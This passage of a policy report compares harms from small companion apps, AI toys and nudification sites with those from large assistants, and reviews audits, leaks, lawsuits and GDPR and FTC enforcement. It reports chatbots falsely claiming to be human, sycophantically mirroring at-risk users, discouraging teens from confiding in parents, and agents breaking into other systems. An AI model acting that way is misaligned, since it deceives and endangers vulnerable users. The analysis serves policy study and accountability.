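### The model or the persona?

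A rented model can give unsafe responses even before Dovecote's company adds a system prompt. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, which they reached through APIs as a small deployer would. Clinicians wrote the scenarios and helped set 22 criteria for a safe response. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria that applied. When the researchers added a system prompt that gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety and avoid fostering dependence, the failure rate fell to 24.9%.

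The improvement was very uneven. Failures involving emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still missed or mishandled indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, and failed to respond properly to self-harm in about three-quarters of the conversations where it came up. Dovecote's six employees could therefore make Wren much less clingy in an afternoon, at no cost, by rewriting the prompt. But that rewrite might not help Wren detect indirect signs of suicide risk, such as a user saying his sister can have his dog.

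If that pattern holds for companion apps generally, counting harms by company doesn't show who could have prevented them. Whoever wrote the persona would be mostly responsible for users' dependence, while a missed hint would often come from a fault in the supplier's model that shows up in dozens of small products.

A model can also become less safe the longer it plays a character. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), GPT-4o mini became unsafe in 17% of one-turn dialogues and 50% of seven-turn ones. Across the ten models tested, 84% of the seven-turn dialogues that became unsafe did so after the first reply. An audit based on single questions, like the study of 16 character platforms, would have missed those failures. Companion apps are built to keep conversations going, so they give such failures more time to develop than a search query does.

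Tests that covered only small products found similar results but allow fewer comparisons. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* presented ten chatbots with six harmful proposals from fictional teenagers. The two companion bots endorsed 58% of the proposals, and the eight therapy-style bots endorsed 25%. Three of the ten supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity", although all ten had reacted to explicit talk of suicide. With only two companion bots in the sample, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, but the missed euphemism matches the findings of the much larger study by Mock and colleagues.

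In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) judged 35.7% of Character.AI's replies to their high-risk personas to be harmful. Most of the harm came from the chatbot warmly agreeing with and mirroring personas who needed someone to disagree with them.

Small apps also break simpler rules. In November 2026, the legal scholar Phillips asked chatbots on several companion services whether they were human, and reported the answers in *The Ticker Tape*. Characters on Character.AI, Nomi and Kindroid said they were, some with caveats about time travel. One character on the app Nastia said it was "fully flesh and blood", while another on the same app admitted it wasn't human. A few screenshots can't establish a failure rate, but they do show that chatbots on these apps sometimes claim to be human, which California's SB 243 was meant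 to prevent.

### Talking toys

AI toys are the clearest case of little-known brands selling AI to people the large AI companies say they did not design it for. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven of these toys for its 2026 holiday report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to find knives in a house and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which the company markets for children as young as three, discussed sexual restraints. The bunny had also failed the year before, and the company had then promised a detailed review.

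Both toys became less reliable as conversations went on. Two others, the Curio Grok rocket and a Ropet robotic pet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on. The Ropet also took photographs in a mode that its maker says prevents them.

In 2025, PIRG's researchers got FoloToy's Kumma bear to talk at length about sex, and FoloToy suspended sales. The bear did much better in a later test, cutting off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. A small company can evidently fix such a product once somebody finds the fault.

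Two of the seven toys PIRG tested failed, which is weak evidence of how often such toys fail. Even if PIRG had chosen the seven at random, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 8% to 64%. The testers were also adults who steered the toys toward sex and knives, and a four-year-old doesn't talk that way. The test can show that a toy has no dependable limit, which is most of what a parent needs to know about it, but not how many children have heard such answers.

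Child-safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site in November 2026, priced from $29 to $499. Many listings promoted the toys for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. Amazon has since begun removing many of them (Ulanoff, 2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*). ChatGPT's own app can hold spoken conversations, so a small child could also hear something harmful from it, but its terms require users to be at least 13, as Daily Voice notes. Many of the toys are marketed to much younger children, so this kind of harm, however rare, probably comes mostly from the companies that put models in toys.

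### Nudification apps and Grok

Nudification clearly has a high rate of harm, since a product that makes fake nude images of people without their consent does harm whenever it works as advertised. Its share is harder to judge. In July 2025, Indicator, a publication on digital deception, analyzed 85 nudification websites. Together they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month, or about 218,000 per site, and Indicator estimated that the trade might bring in as much as $36 million a year. Like the fifty apps, these sites are small individually but have a large combined audience.

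One large service also briefly produced such images. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok would edit a posted photograph of a woman to show her in a bikini or less. From a sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature that January, the month Grok's share of the US chatbot market reached 17.8%, a figure Liao and colleagues cite.

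At 18.5 million visitors a month, the 85 websites would have had about 6.8 million visitors in 11 days. If a little under half of them had made one image each, the sites would have matched Grok's 3 million images, but nobody knows how many did. The campaign group also counted images of people in swimwear and did not check whether the people in them had consented, so some of Grok's images were harmless, while nearly everything a nudification site produces is a violation.

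The comparison is rough, but it shows that large companies cause this harm too. A large service that drops its safeguards can rival the specialists' output within days, because it already has the users, the photographs and a place to publish the results. The specialists probably produce more over a year with Grok's feature restricted. They also have less of a reputation to protect and can reopen under a new name.

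### Leaked conversations

A companion app's records are unusually damaging if they leak, and a company of six people may have nobody whose job is to secure them. In 2025 the security publication Cybernews found an open server belonging to the developer of two little-known companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. It exposed 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from over 400,000 users. In January 2026, Wired reported that the toy maker Bondu had left about 50,000 conversations between its toys and children open to anyone with a Google account.

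Some of the apps that build on others' models and leak data have a very large number of users. Early in 2026, 404 Media reported that a researcher had been able to access 300 million messages from 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions to models from several large suppliers. The messages included questions about drugs, crimes and suicide. The researcher could reach them because the app's developer had made a basic mistake in setting up its database.

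Conversations with large companies' chatbots have also become public, though the best-known case had a different cause. In 2025 Fast Company found about 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. They appeared there because users had shared them and ticked a box that let search engines find them. OpenAI then removed the option.

Leaks are better evidence of actual harm than scripted tests because they expose real people's messages, but they are poor evidence of whether small companies cause harm more often than large ones. Researchers who scan the internet for open databases will mainly find companies that make elementary errors, and will miss an employee who reads users' chats or an intruder who leaves no trace. A small company may also never learn that someone copied its data. The published cases suggest that small apps leak more often per user, but nobody has checked large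 and small companies in the same way.

### OpenAI in court

Most of the legal action is against the largest company in the business, not small ones. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. They also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. They are seeking changes to the product, civil penalties and damages.

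People make almost the same complaints about companion apps. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. All the incidents may predate the teen version that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. The nonprofit Common Sense Media has since found that some of that version's protections don't work as intended, and wants ChatGPT restricted to adults until they do. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) had similarly concluded that nobody under 18 should use Character.AI, Nomi or Replika.

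Florida had sued OpenAI in June. Its attorney general has asked the court to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. British Columbia followed in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). One was brought by the parents of Adam Raine. Google faces a suit alleging that Gemini drove a man to suicide.

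Some of the litigation concerns dangers other than intimate harms. The eight states also complain about AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announces a suit over cybersecurity incidents alone, so including California in a count of intimate harms would inflate the total.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations in these complaints are true. But a lawsuit has one advantage over an audit, because it concerns what happened to a named person. If the cases go far enough, the parties will have to hand over internal records, which might contain the figures that outsiders lack.

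The number of suits is weaker evidence. ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, according to the states themselves, so it would attract about half of all suits even if it were no more dangerous than the average chatbot. Its share would be higher still because lawyers prefer defendants who can pay. A family whose son died after months with Wren might have as strong a case as the Raines and still not find a lawyer willing to sue a company with six employees.

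Tests of ChatGPT support some of the allegations. In a test described in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a self-harming 13-year-old, and ChatGPT gave harmful answers 44% of the time, including toxic doses of common medicines. The 2026 studies suggest that OpenAI's newer models do considerably better, but a product with so many users can hurt a lot of people even if its failure rate is low.

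### A designation based on size

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A service qualifies if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, including assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being.

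The Commission based ChatGPT's designation on its number of users, not on injuries, so the designation is not a finding that ChatGPT is harmful. It does show how many people a failure could affect. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts ChatGPT's search users in the EU at 159.1 million and notes that they are only some of the people who use it. At that scale, a serious failure that affects one user in 100,000 would affect about 1,600 people, compared with ten at Dovecote if it had a million users.

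The designation covers ChatGPT's search function, so it is unclear how far the new duties will extend to personal conversations, such as those of a user who talks to ChatGPT every night about his divorce. If OpenAI's risk assessments do cover such conversations, its outside auditors may soon know more about them than anyone knows about those on companion apps.

### The missing numbers

Calculating each company's share of the harm would require knowing how many people use its product, how often they raise something dangerous, how often the product responds badly, and how often a bad response leads to an injury. Audits measure only how often products respond badly. Traffic firms estimate the number of users, and OpenAI has published a figure for how often its users raise something dangerous. No company appears to publish how often bad responses lead to injuries.

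Databases of AI incidents don't reliably show whether harms are concentrated in small companies, because they draw largely on news reports. A death involving ChatGPT is news, but a death involving an app with 30,000 users may not be, and the police and the family might never learn that the app existed. The bias can also run the other way when reporters look for shocking apps, since a toy that talks about bondage makes a better story than an assistant that gives mediocre advice to millions.

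From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators of every size to report annually on crisis referrals. These reports could provide the first figures that allow a direct comparison between small and large companies. But an app that misses hints of a crisis will refer fewer people than one that catches them, and so would look safer. A regulator could correct for this by sending the same test messages to each app and measuring what fraction it catches.

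### Which harms belong where

The evidence supports different answers for different harms, with different degrees of confidence.

| Harm | Higher rate | Larger share | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys that give children sexual or dangerous answers | Small toy brands | Small toy brands | Fairly high |
| Sexual images of real people | Nudification sites | Nudification sites in most months; Grok for a time | Moderate |
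| Bad responses to users in crisis | Companion apps, and Grok | Large general assistants | Moderate |
| Leaks of intimate chats | Probably small apps | Unknown | Low |
| Emotional dependence | Probably companion apps | Unknown | Low |
| Reinforced delusions and bad medical advice | Unknown | Probably large general assistants | Low |

The row on crises matters most to the dispute over frontier rules because it concerns deaths. Companion apps respond badly to suicidal users several times as often as general assistants do, but general assistants probably see so many more of these users that most of the bad responses come from large companies. An estimate of how often crises arise on companion apps could reverse this conclusion. If 10% of their users were in crisis instead of a fraction of 1%, a few dozen mid-sized apps would produce more bad responses than ChatGPT.

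Dependence is harder to attribute to small or large companies, because it has no agreed definition and develops over months, longer than any audit has simulated. Wren is meant to be a friend, which most users of a general assistant don't want. But if one in a hundred ChatGPT users came to rely on it as others rely on Wren, they would outnumber the users of any companion app except the largest ones. Accusations about delusions and medical advice are mostly against OpenAI, and none of the studies that compared companions with assistants measured either harm separately.

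The premise that small companies cause most of the harm is therefore right about toys, mostly right about nudification and probably wrong about suicidal crises. Frontier rules still would not remedy intimate harms, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes deaths that occur separately, whether the company involved is large or small. A use rule would cover both kinds of company if it included general assistants.

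## What data-protection enforcement shows

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs how organizations handle information about people. It covers both companion apps and general assistants, and has no compute or revenue threshold. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used it against Replika, Character.AI, ChatGPT and a nudification service.

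### How the GDPR reaches a six-person company

Most GDPR duties fall on the data controller, the person or company that decides why and how to process personal data. Dovecote's company decided to store months of conversations so that Wren could bring them up later, so it is a controller, and would be one whether it called an API, fine-tuned an open-weight model or trained its own. A supplier that only runs the model on Dovecote's instructions is a "processor", which has fewer duties, but if it uses the messages for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use.

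A controller needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, such as the user's consent or a contract that it can't fulfill without the data. It must explain those uses clearly, collect no more than it needs, keep the data secure and design its product with these duties in mind. Information about a person's health or sex life has extra protection. Companion apps collect a lot of it, and a company like Dovecote's would usually need explicit consent to use it. The law's allowances for small companies mostly concern record-keeping.

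A company with no office in the EU must also comply if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. Under the "one-stop shop" rule, a company with an EU base deals mainly with the authority in that base's country. A company without an EU base can face a separate case in every member state where it has users, so it may be worse placed than a much larger rival that has one.

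The maximum GDPR fine for the more serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The average romantic or adult companion app takes in about $1.5 million a year, and 4% of that is $60,000, but its maximum fine is still €20 million. The AI Act gives small companies the lower of its two limits. Authorities must keep GDPR fines proportionate, so a company like Dovecote's would be very unlikely to face the maximum.

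### Replika, from block to fine

Replika belongs to Luka, a San Francisco company. Users can set up their chatbot as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. In early 2023, journalists published detailed accounts of testing the app. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cites these accounts as the reason for acting. The Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked its app and website there.

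On June 22, 2023, after 140 days, the Garante suspended the block on six conditions, according to its final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka had to show users an updated privacy policy before they signed up, put an age gate on every registration page, and stop children from entering a different birth date right after being refused. It also had to let users exercise their data rights easily, and submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users report inappropriate replies. Three weeks later, Luka wrote that it had met all six conditions.

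The Garante sent formal charges in February 2024. Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing. The final decision came on April 10, 2025, a little over 26 months after the block, which is longer than many companion apps have existed. The Garante announced a €5 million fine that May.

The Garante judged Luka on its practices as of February 2, 2023, and found three groups of breaches. The first concerned the legal basis for processing data. Luka said in its privacy policy that it processed data when this was necessary for the service, when users had consented, or when the law otherwise authorized it. The policy didn't match any of these grounds to particular uses, and gave none for using data to develop the language model. Luka later produced a risk assessment that relied on its "legitimate interest" in developing the model, but the document was undated and unsigned, and lacked the reasoning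 the law requires for that ground.

Luka had also failed to inform users properly. Its privacy policy was only in English and didn't explain how long Luka kept data or make clear that the service was for adults. The policy also stated that users consented to having their data sent to the United States, although Luka later told the Garante that no such transfer took place.

The third group concerned children. Luka maintained that its mobile app already had an age gate before the block. The Garante found that registration had required only a name, an email address and a gender, and that nothing stopped users who then told the chatbot they were minors. Because Luka did not officially offer Replika to children, it escaped the charge that it lacked valid consent for their data. But for the same reason, it had no need for that data, so collecting it broke the rule against gathering more than necessary.

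The Garante's technical staff tested Replika again for the final decision, 21 months after Luka had reported meeting the conditions, and found that the age checks still had faults. A child could register with a false birth date, then enter the real one in the profile settings and keep the account. The 24-hour wait after a refused registration didn't work in a browser's private mode. If users plainly said they were under 18, the app asked them to confirm they were over 18, and it mostly ignored less direct signs of their age. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix these faults and the remaining ones in its privacy policy.

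Luka had argued that the case belonged to the Dutch authority, because some of its staff, including decision-makers, worked in the Netherlands. The Garante replied that Luka had given neither the name nor the address of any Dutch company, and that Luka's terms of service mentioned only Delaware and San Francisco. The Garante used Luka's letter, which confirmed that the company had promptly blocked Italian users, as evidence that Luka had offered Replika in Italy.

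The Garante's press release *AI* announced a separate inquiry into the model behind Replika. The inquiry covers the data Luka used to train the model, whether Luka anonymized that data, and its risk assessments. Luka says it improves the model with users' ratings and short pieces of conversation, after removing names and other identifiers. This inquiry comes closest to regulating a model's development, and does so without reference to the model's size. The Garante's *Press Room*, a selection of its main announcements up to late July 2026, lists no result.

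It is also unclear whether Luka has paid anything. According to Enforcement Tracker's *Luka Inc*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, Luka could have halved the fine by paying within 60 days. It appealed instead. An undated note on the Garante's press release describes the appeal as pending. Neither a ruling nor a payment appears to be public. The Garante has also withheld its calculation of the fine while the appeal continues.

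### Character.AI and Clothoff

The Garante opened its inquiry into Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, on November 7, 2024 and decided the case almost 20 months later, on July 3, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*. It fined the company €158,000. Reuters' *Italy privacy watchdog fines Character.AI owner over age-check failures* reports that the company's main faults were telling users too little about what it did with their data, being late to assess the risks of its processing and to appoint an EU representative, and failing to protect minors adequately.

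The Garante also ordered Character.AI to make its age checks work, keep blocked minors from registering again, and make minors' profiles private by default, according to IT之家's *Character.AI 因数据和未成年人保护问题在意大利被罚 15.8 万欧元* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. These orders resemble the ones Luka received over Replika, although Character.AI allowed minors and Replika officially didn't.

On October 3, 2025, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, announced that it had ordered Clothoff, a nudification service, to immediately stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante (2026) explains that it investigated after receiving several reports about deepfakes, and that Clothoff's operator is based in the British Virgin Islands. The European Audiovisual Observatory described the order as another precedent for applying the GDPR to high-risk generative AI, and noted that the AI Act's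 labeling rules for AI-generated content were not yet in force.

Data-protection law suits this kind of harm well because it protects the person in a photograph as well as the customer who uploads it. The customer might claim the GDPR's exception for purely personal activities, but the service can't. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, could therefore act against Clothoff more than a year before the EU's explicit ban on nudification apps took effect. It is less clear what the order achieved. The Garante's selection of announcements includes no later fine on Clothoff, and an operator on a Caribbean island has little reason to obey an Italian authority unless that authority can take away something it wants.

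### The fine on OpenAI

OpenAI received the largest of the Italian chatbot fines, which a court later annulled. On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante blocked the service in Italy. OpenAI made changes and resumed service on April 28, but the investigation continued, and on November 2, 2024, the Garante fined the company €15 million.

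The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, summarizes the charges against OpenAI in its judgment: the company had not shown a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had informed people poorly, had no system for checking ages, had failed to report the March breach to the Garante, and had not run a publicity campaign that the Garante ordered in 2023. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

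OpenAI didn't have to pay while it appealed, but the court required it to provide a guarantee from a major bank or insurer for the full €15 million. A company like Dovecote's might struggle to get a guarantee even for €158,000.

The Tribunale di Roma annulled the Garante's decision in March 2026 because the wrong authority had made it. The Irish authority had recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU base on February 15, 2024, 20 days after the Garante notified OpenAI of formal proceedings. The Garante had passed continuing breaches to Ireland but kept those it considered complete before that date. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities coordinate, that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if nobody has made a final decision. The opinion describes the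 problem as "mainly" one of continuing breaches, and the court took that word to mean that it could also include completed ones.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out. The legal scholars Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), find its reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warn that it leaves a gap in enforcement for the period when companies launched these products. Companies often launch first and open a European office later, so if other courts follow Rome, a company might be able to remove a case from the authority that started it by opening an EU office. A large company can do this more easily than Dovecote's company can, because the EU base has to be real. Luka may try to use the ruling in its appeal, but it would have to prove that its Dutch office existed and qualified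 as an EU base before April 2025.

| | First step | Decision | Time between | Fine | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Block, February 2, 2023 | April 10, 2025 | 26 months | €5 million | Appealed; no ruling reported |
| ChatGPT | Block, March 30, 2023 | November 2, 2024 | 19 months | €15 million | Annulled in March 2026 |
| Character.AI | Inquiry, November 7, 2024 | July 3, 2026 | 20 months | €158,000 | No payment or appeal reported |
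| Clothoff | Stop order, October 2025 | None announced | – | None announced | Unknown |

The blocks worked much faster than the fines. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a Cross-Border Data Forum commentary, harshly criticizes the lack of formal decisions but credits the Italian block with major changes to ChatGPT. Within weeks, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. Luka also added its age gate after it was blocked, about two years before it was fined.

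However, a block cuts off all of a service's users. The order against Replika made no provision for lonely people who had confided in it for years, and they lost access along with any children who were using it. A block also works only on a company that wants to come back. OpenAI and Luka did, but a nudification site can reopen under another name.

### Why Luka's fine was thirty times larger

The fines were not based on the number of users. Luka's was nearly 32 times as large as Character Technologies', although both companies sell AI companions and Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users.

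The Replika and ChatGPT cases both included breaches of Article 6, which requires a legal basis for using personal data, but Digital Policy Alert does not list that article for Character.AI. A breach of Article 6 matters more than a late form, because a company without a legal basis shouldn't be using the data at all. Several of Character.AI's faults were failures to do something on time. It also had some protections for children by the time of the decision, and had stopped minors from using open-ended chat at the end of 2025. By contrast, the Garante judged Luka on a date when it found no age checks.

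Luka's conduct may also have counted against it. The GDPR requires authorities to consider how far a company cooperated, and Luka didn't answer the formal charges. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy three months after its fine, and the Garante may have known it was in financial difficulty and fined it less for that reason. The Garante has withheld its calculation, so outsiders can't tell how much weight each factor had. The difference in breaches is the best-supported explanation, but it seems unlikely to account for a 32-fold difference in fines on its own.

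A fine that is trivial for one company can ruin another. Character Technologies' €158,000 fine was less than one euro cent per monthly user. For an app with the average revenue of $1.5 million a year, the same fine would be 12% of annual revenue, and Luka's €5 million fine would be almost four years' revenue. AFP's *Italy fines Meta $880 mn over photo privacy* (2026) reports that Italy fined Meta about $880 million in November 2026 for accessing photographs and videos through its Android app without specific consent. That is nearly 4,900 times Character Technologies' fine.

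### Few large fines, and few ways to collect them abroad

Enforcement Tracker ranks Luka's fine 74th of 3,051, so almost 98% of the fines it records are no larger. Fines in the millions are therefore rare, whatever the company's size. The database ranks fines by country and sector but not by company size, so its rankings don't show what share went to companies as small as Dovecote's. It also omits fines that authorities never publish.

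Italy accounts for 543 of those fines, or about 18%, although around 30 countries apply the GDPR. Enforcement against companion apps has depended on Italy even more. Any national authority could have pursued Luka over Replika, but the EDPB's case summary, *AI*, lists the case as purely national. A Portuguese user of Replika benefited from it only where Luka chose to change the app for everyone. Cross-Border Data Forum found that no authority besides Italy's Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, though Spain, Poland, France and several German states had opened investigations in 2023.

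A shortage of staff and money is part of the reason. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed people at data protection authorities across the EU for *GDPR in Practice* (2024), and many said they lacked the resources for all their tasks. Complaints took up so much of their time that they had little left for investigations of their own. The Garante opened both the Replika and Character.AI cases on its own initiative. An authority that only handles complaints might never open such cases, because users attached to a companion may not want to report it, and children may not know they can.

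Collecting the money is harder still if the company has no assets in Europe. The GDPR gives an Italian authority no power to seize a bank account in California, and American courts generally don't enforce foreign fines. A company without an EU base must usually appoint a representative there to receive official letters, but the representative isn't liable for the company's fines.

No one seems to have published a count of how many fines on companies outside the EU are paid, and the best-known example isn't encouraging. In 2022, Italy's Garante fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition service from photographs on the internet, €20 million. France's authority fined it the same amount that year and ordered it to stop collecting photographs of people in France. In 2023 the French authority added €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it had obeyed. Clearview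 had little to lose in Europe. A companion app with paying European subscribers has more to lose, since an authority can order it to stop serving them, but that threat is weak if the app earns almost nothing there.

Even a fine on a company with plenty of European assets may not survive an appeal. In the same month as the OpenAI ruling, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. The court mostly agreed that Amazon had broken the law, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed whether Amazon was at fault and whether the amount was proportionate. Luka might make a similar argument against its own fine.

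### What the GDPR costs small developers

The most striking evidence against applying such a law to small companies comes from Google's app store. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019, comparing the store before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. About a third of the available apps left, and new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, they estimated that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

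Fixed costs would explain why small developers suffer most. If hiring a lawyer, writing a risk assessment and rebuilding the sign-up page cost $20,000, an app that earns $1.5 million a year would spend 1.3% of its revenue on them. Companion apps outside the top tenth earned an average of about $60,000 a year, so the same work would take a third of the average app's revenue, and some of those developers would sensibly give up.

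The fall in new apps is more worrying than the loss of existing ones. Many of the apps that disappeared had hardly any users, and some developers may have abandoned theirs long before. But Janssen and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance which new app will succeed, so halving the number of launches also removes some future hits.

The before-and-after design is a more serious weakness. The GDPR applied across the EU at once, and developers usually offer the same app worldwide, so it is hard to find apps that the law didn't affect. Anything else that changed in 2018, such as Google's rules for developers, could account for part of the drop. The estimate of consumers' losses also leaves out whatever they gained in privacy. If an app left because its owner couldn't justify collecting people's contacts, the law was partly intended to have that effect.

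The study gives a good reason to keep paperwork light for the smallest companies. It is weaker evidence about companion apps, which have multiplied since, including 128 that launched in about half of 2025. The changes that Luka still had to make in April 2025 were also not particularly expensive. It had to translate a privacy policy, state how long it kept data, and stop children from changing their birth dates without a check.

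### Harm from a lawful controller

The GDPR covers some intimate harms well. It requires companies to secure their data and report serious breaches, so it applies directly to a developer who leaves millions of private messages on an open server. It still applies to the messages if the company goes bankrupt, because whoever buys them becomes their controller. But it applies much less to what a chatbot tells its users.

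Suppose Dovecote's company does everything the Garante asked of Luka. It publishes an Italian privacy policy, obtains explicit consent, encrypts its database, and checks every user's age effectively. A 40-year-old man then spends four hours a night talking to the chatbot Wren, whose persona still hates goodbyes. He mentions that his sister can have the dog, a possible warning sign of suicide, and Wren asks what breed it is. The company has handled his data lawfully, and no article of the GDPR clearly requires it to give him the number of a crisis line.

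The Replika case had the same limit. In its finding on missing age checks, the Garante criticized replies that were unsuitable for children and other vulnerable people, and it mentioned reports of self-harm linked to the app as evidence of how serious the lack of checks was. It did not order any change in how Replika treats lonely adults.

The Garante also left open the most important question about confessions to a chatbot, which is whether users who volunteer details about their health or sex lives give explicit consent to the use of those details. Luka had argued that they do, but it's doubtful that someone who types a secret to a chatbot is consenting to everything a company might do with it. The Garante's first order cited Article 9, which protects such details, but the formal charges a year later didn't include it, so the Garante didn't rule on Luka's argument in its final decision.

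An ambitious authority could go further. The GDPR requires processing to be fair, and Dovecote might break that rule if it used a man's stored confidences to make him feel guilty about logging off. Before starting high-risk processing, a company must also assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, which could include manipulation. The Garante faulted Character Technologies for making this assessment late. An authority that also examined the assessment's contents could ask why Wren needs to remember who ended a relationship.

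But data-protection law is a poor tool for judging conversations, and using it that way can reduce users' privacy. The Garante suggested that Luka analyze users' language to find children who had lied about their age. To do that, a company has to scan everyone's intimate messages, including those of adults who chose the app because they believed nobody would read them.

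## What consumer-protection enforcement shows

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. When an app misleads or harms its users, the federal agency most likely to act is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Its main tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Some industries, such as banking, have other regulators. The ban has no exemption for small companies, so it covers Dovecote's.

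### What counts as deceptive or unfair

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A company must also have evidence for a factual claim before making it. If Dovecote advertised that Wren relieves depression without ever having tested this, it would break the law even if a later trial found that Wren helped.

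A practice can be unfair without any false statement. Under the test in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, a decision about the writing tool Rytr, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Wren's dislike of goodbyes would be hard to judge by this test. A suicide is a substantial injury, but the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness says emotional harm alone ordinarily isn't enough, which might exclude dependence. Dovecote's company would reply that any user can close the app. That reply is stronger for an adult than for a 12-year-old, and it is weak if the company wrote the persona to make leaving feel cruel. The FTC would then have to weigh the injury against the comfort other users get from Wren.

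The FTC usually can't seek a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5. It can order a company to stop and can sometimes obtain refunds, though the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* eliminated the quickest way to get them. The FTC can seek penalties if the company later violates the order, which typically lasts 20 years. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per violation.

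Some specific rules carry penalties for a first violation. The children's privacy rule requires a parent's consent before a company knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13. If Dovecote collected data from 100 such children without consent, and a court counted one violation per child, its company could face up to $5.3 million in penalties. The rule does not cover 15-year-olds. Since May 2026 the FTC has also enforced a law that gives websites 48 hours to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, but it is aimed mainly at sites that host such images.

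FTC orders can also bind a company's owners if they took part in the violation or had the power to stop it. In October 2026 the FTC, Utah and Nevada sued a contact lens retailer and its owner, according to the law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (October 13, 2026). Three days later, a Texas court entered a default judgment against a roofing company and its owner. If an order bound only a six-person company, its founders could close it and sell the same product under another name.

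### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay, a small deployer, sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer" for $36 every two months. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the company built the service from a language-processing model, chatbot software and an API connection to ChatGPT, none of which had been trained on a complete and current body of American law. DoNotPay employed no lawyers to check the results, and its staff had not tested most of the legal features.

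A customer who wanted to sue over an assault could enter only a short phrase about what had happened, and the service then produced a half-page letter demanding money. Another feature was supposed to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but it could not do so. The company's website also displayed praise attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* that came from a high-school student's post on a site the newspaper ran for young people.

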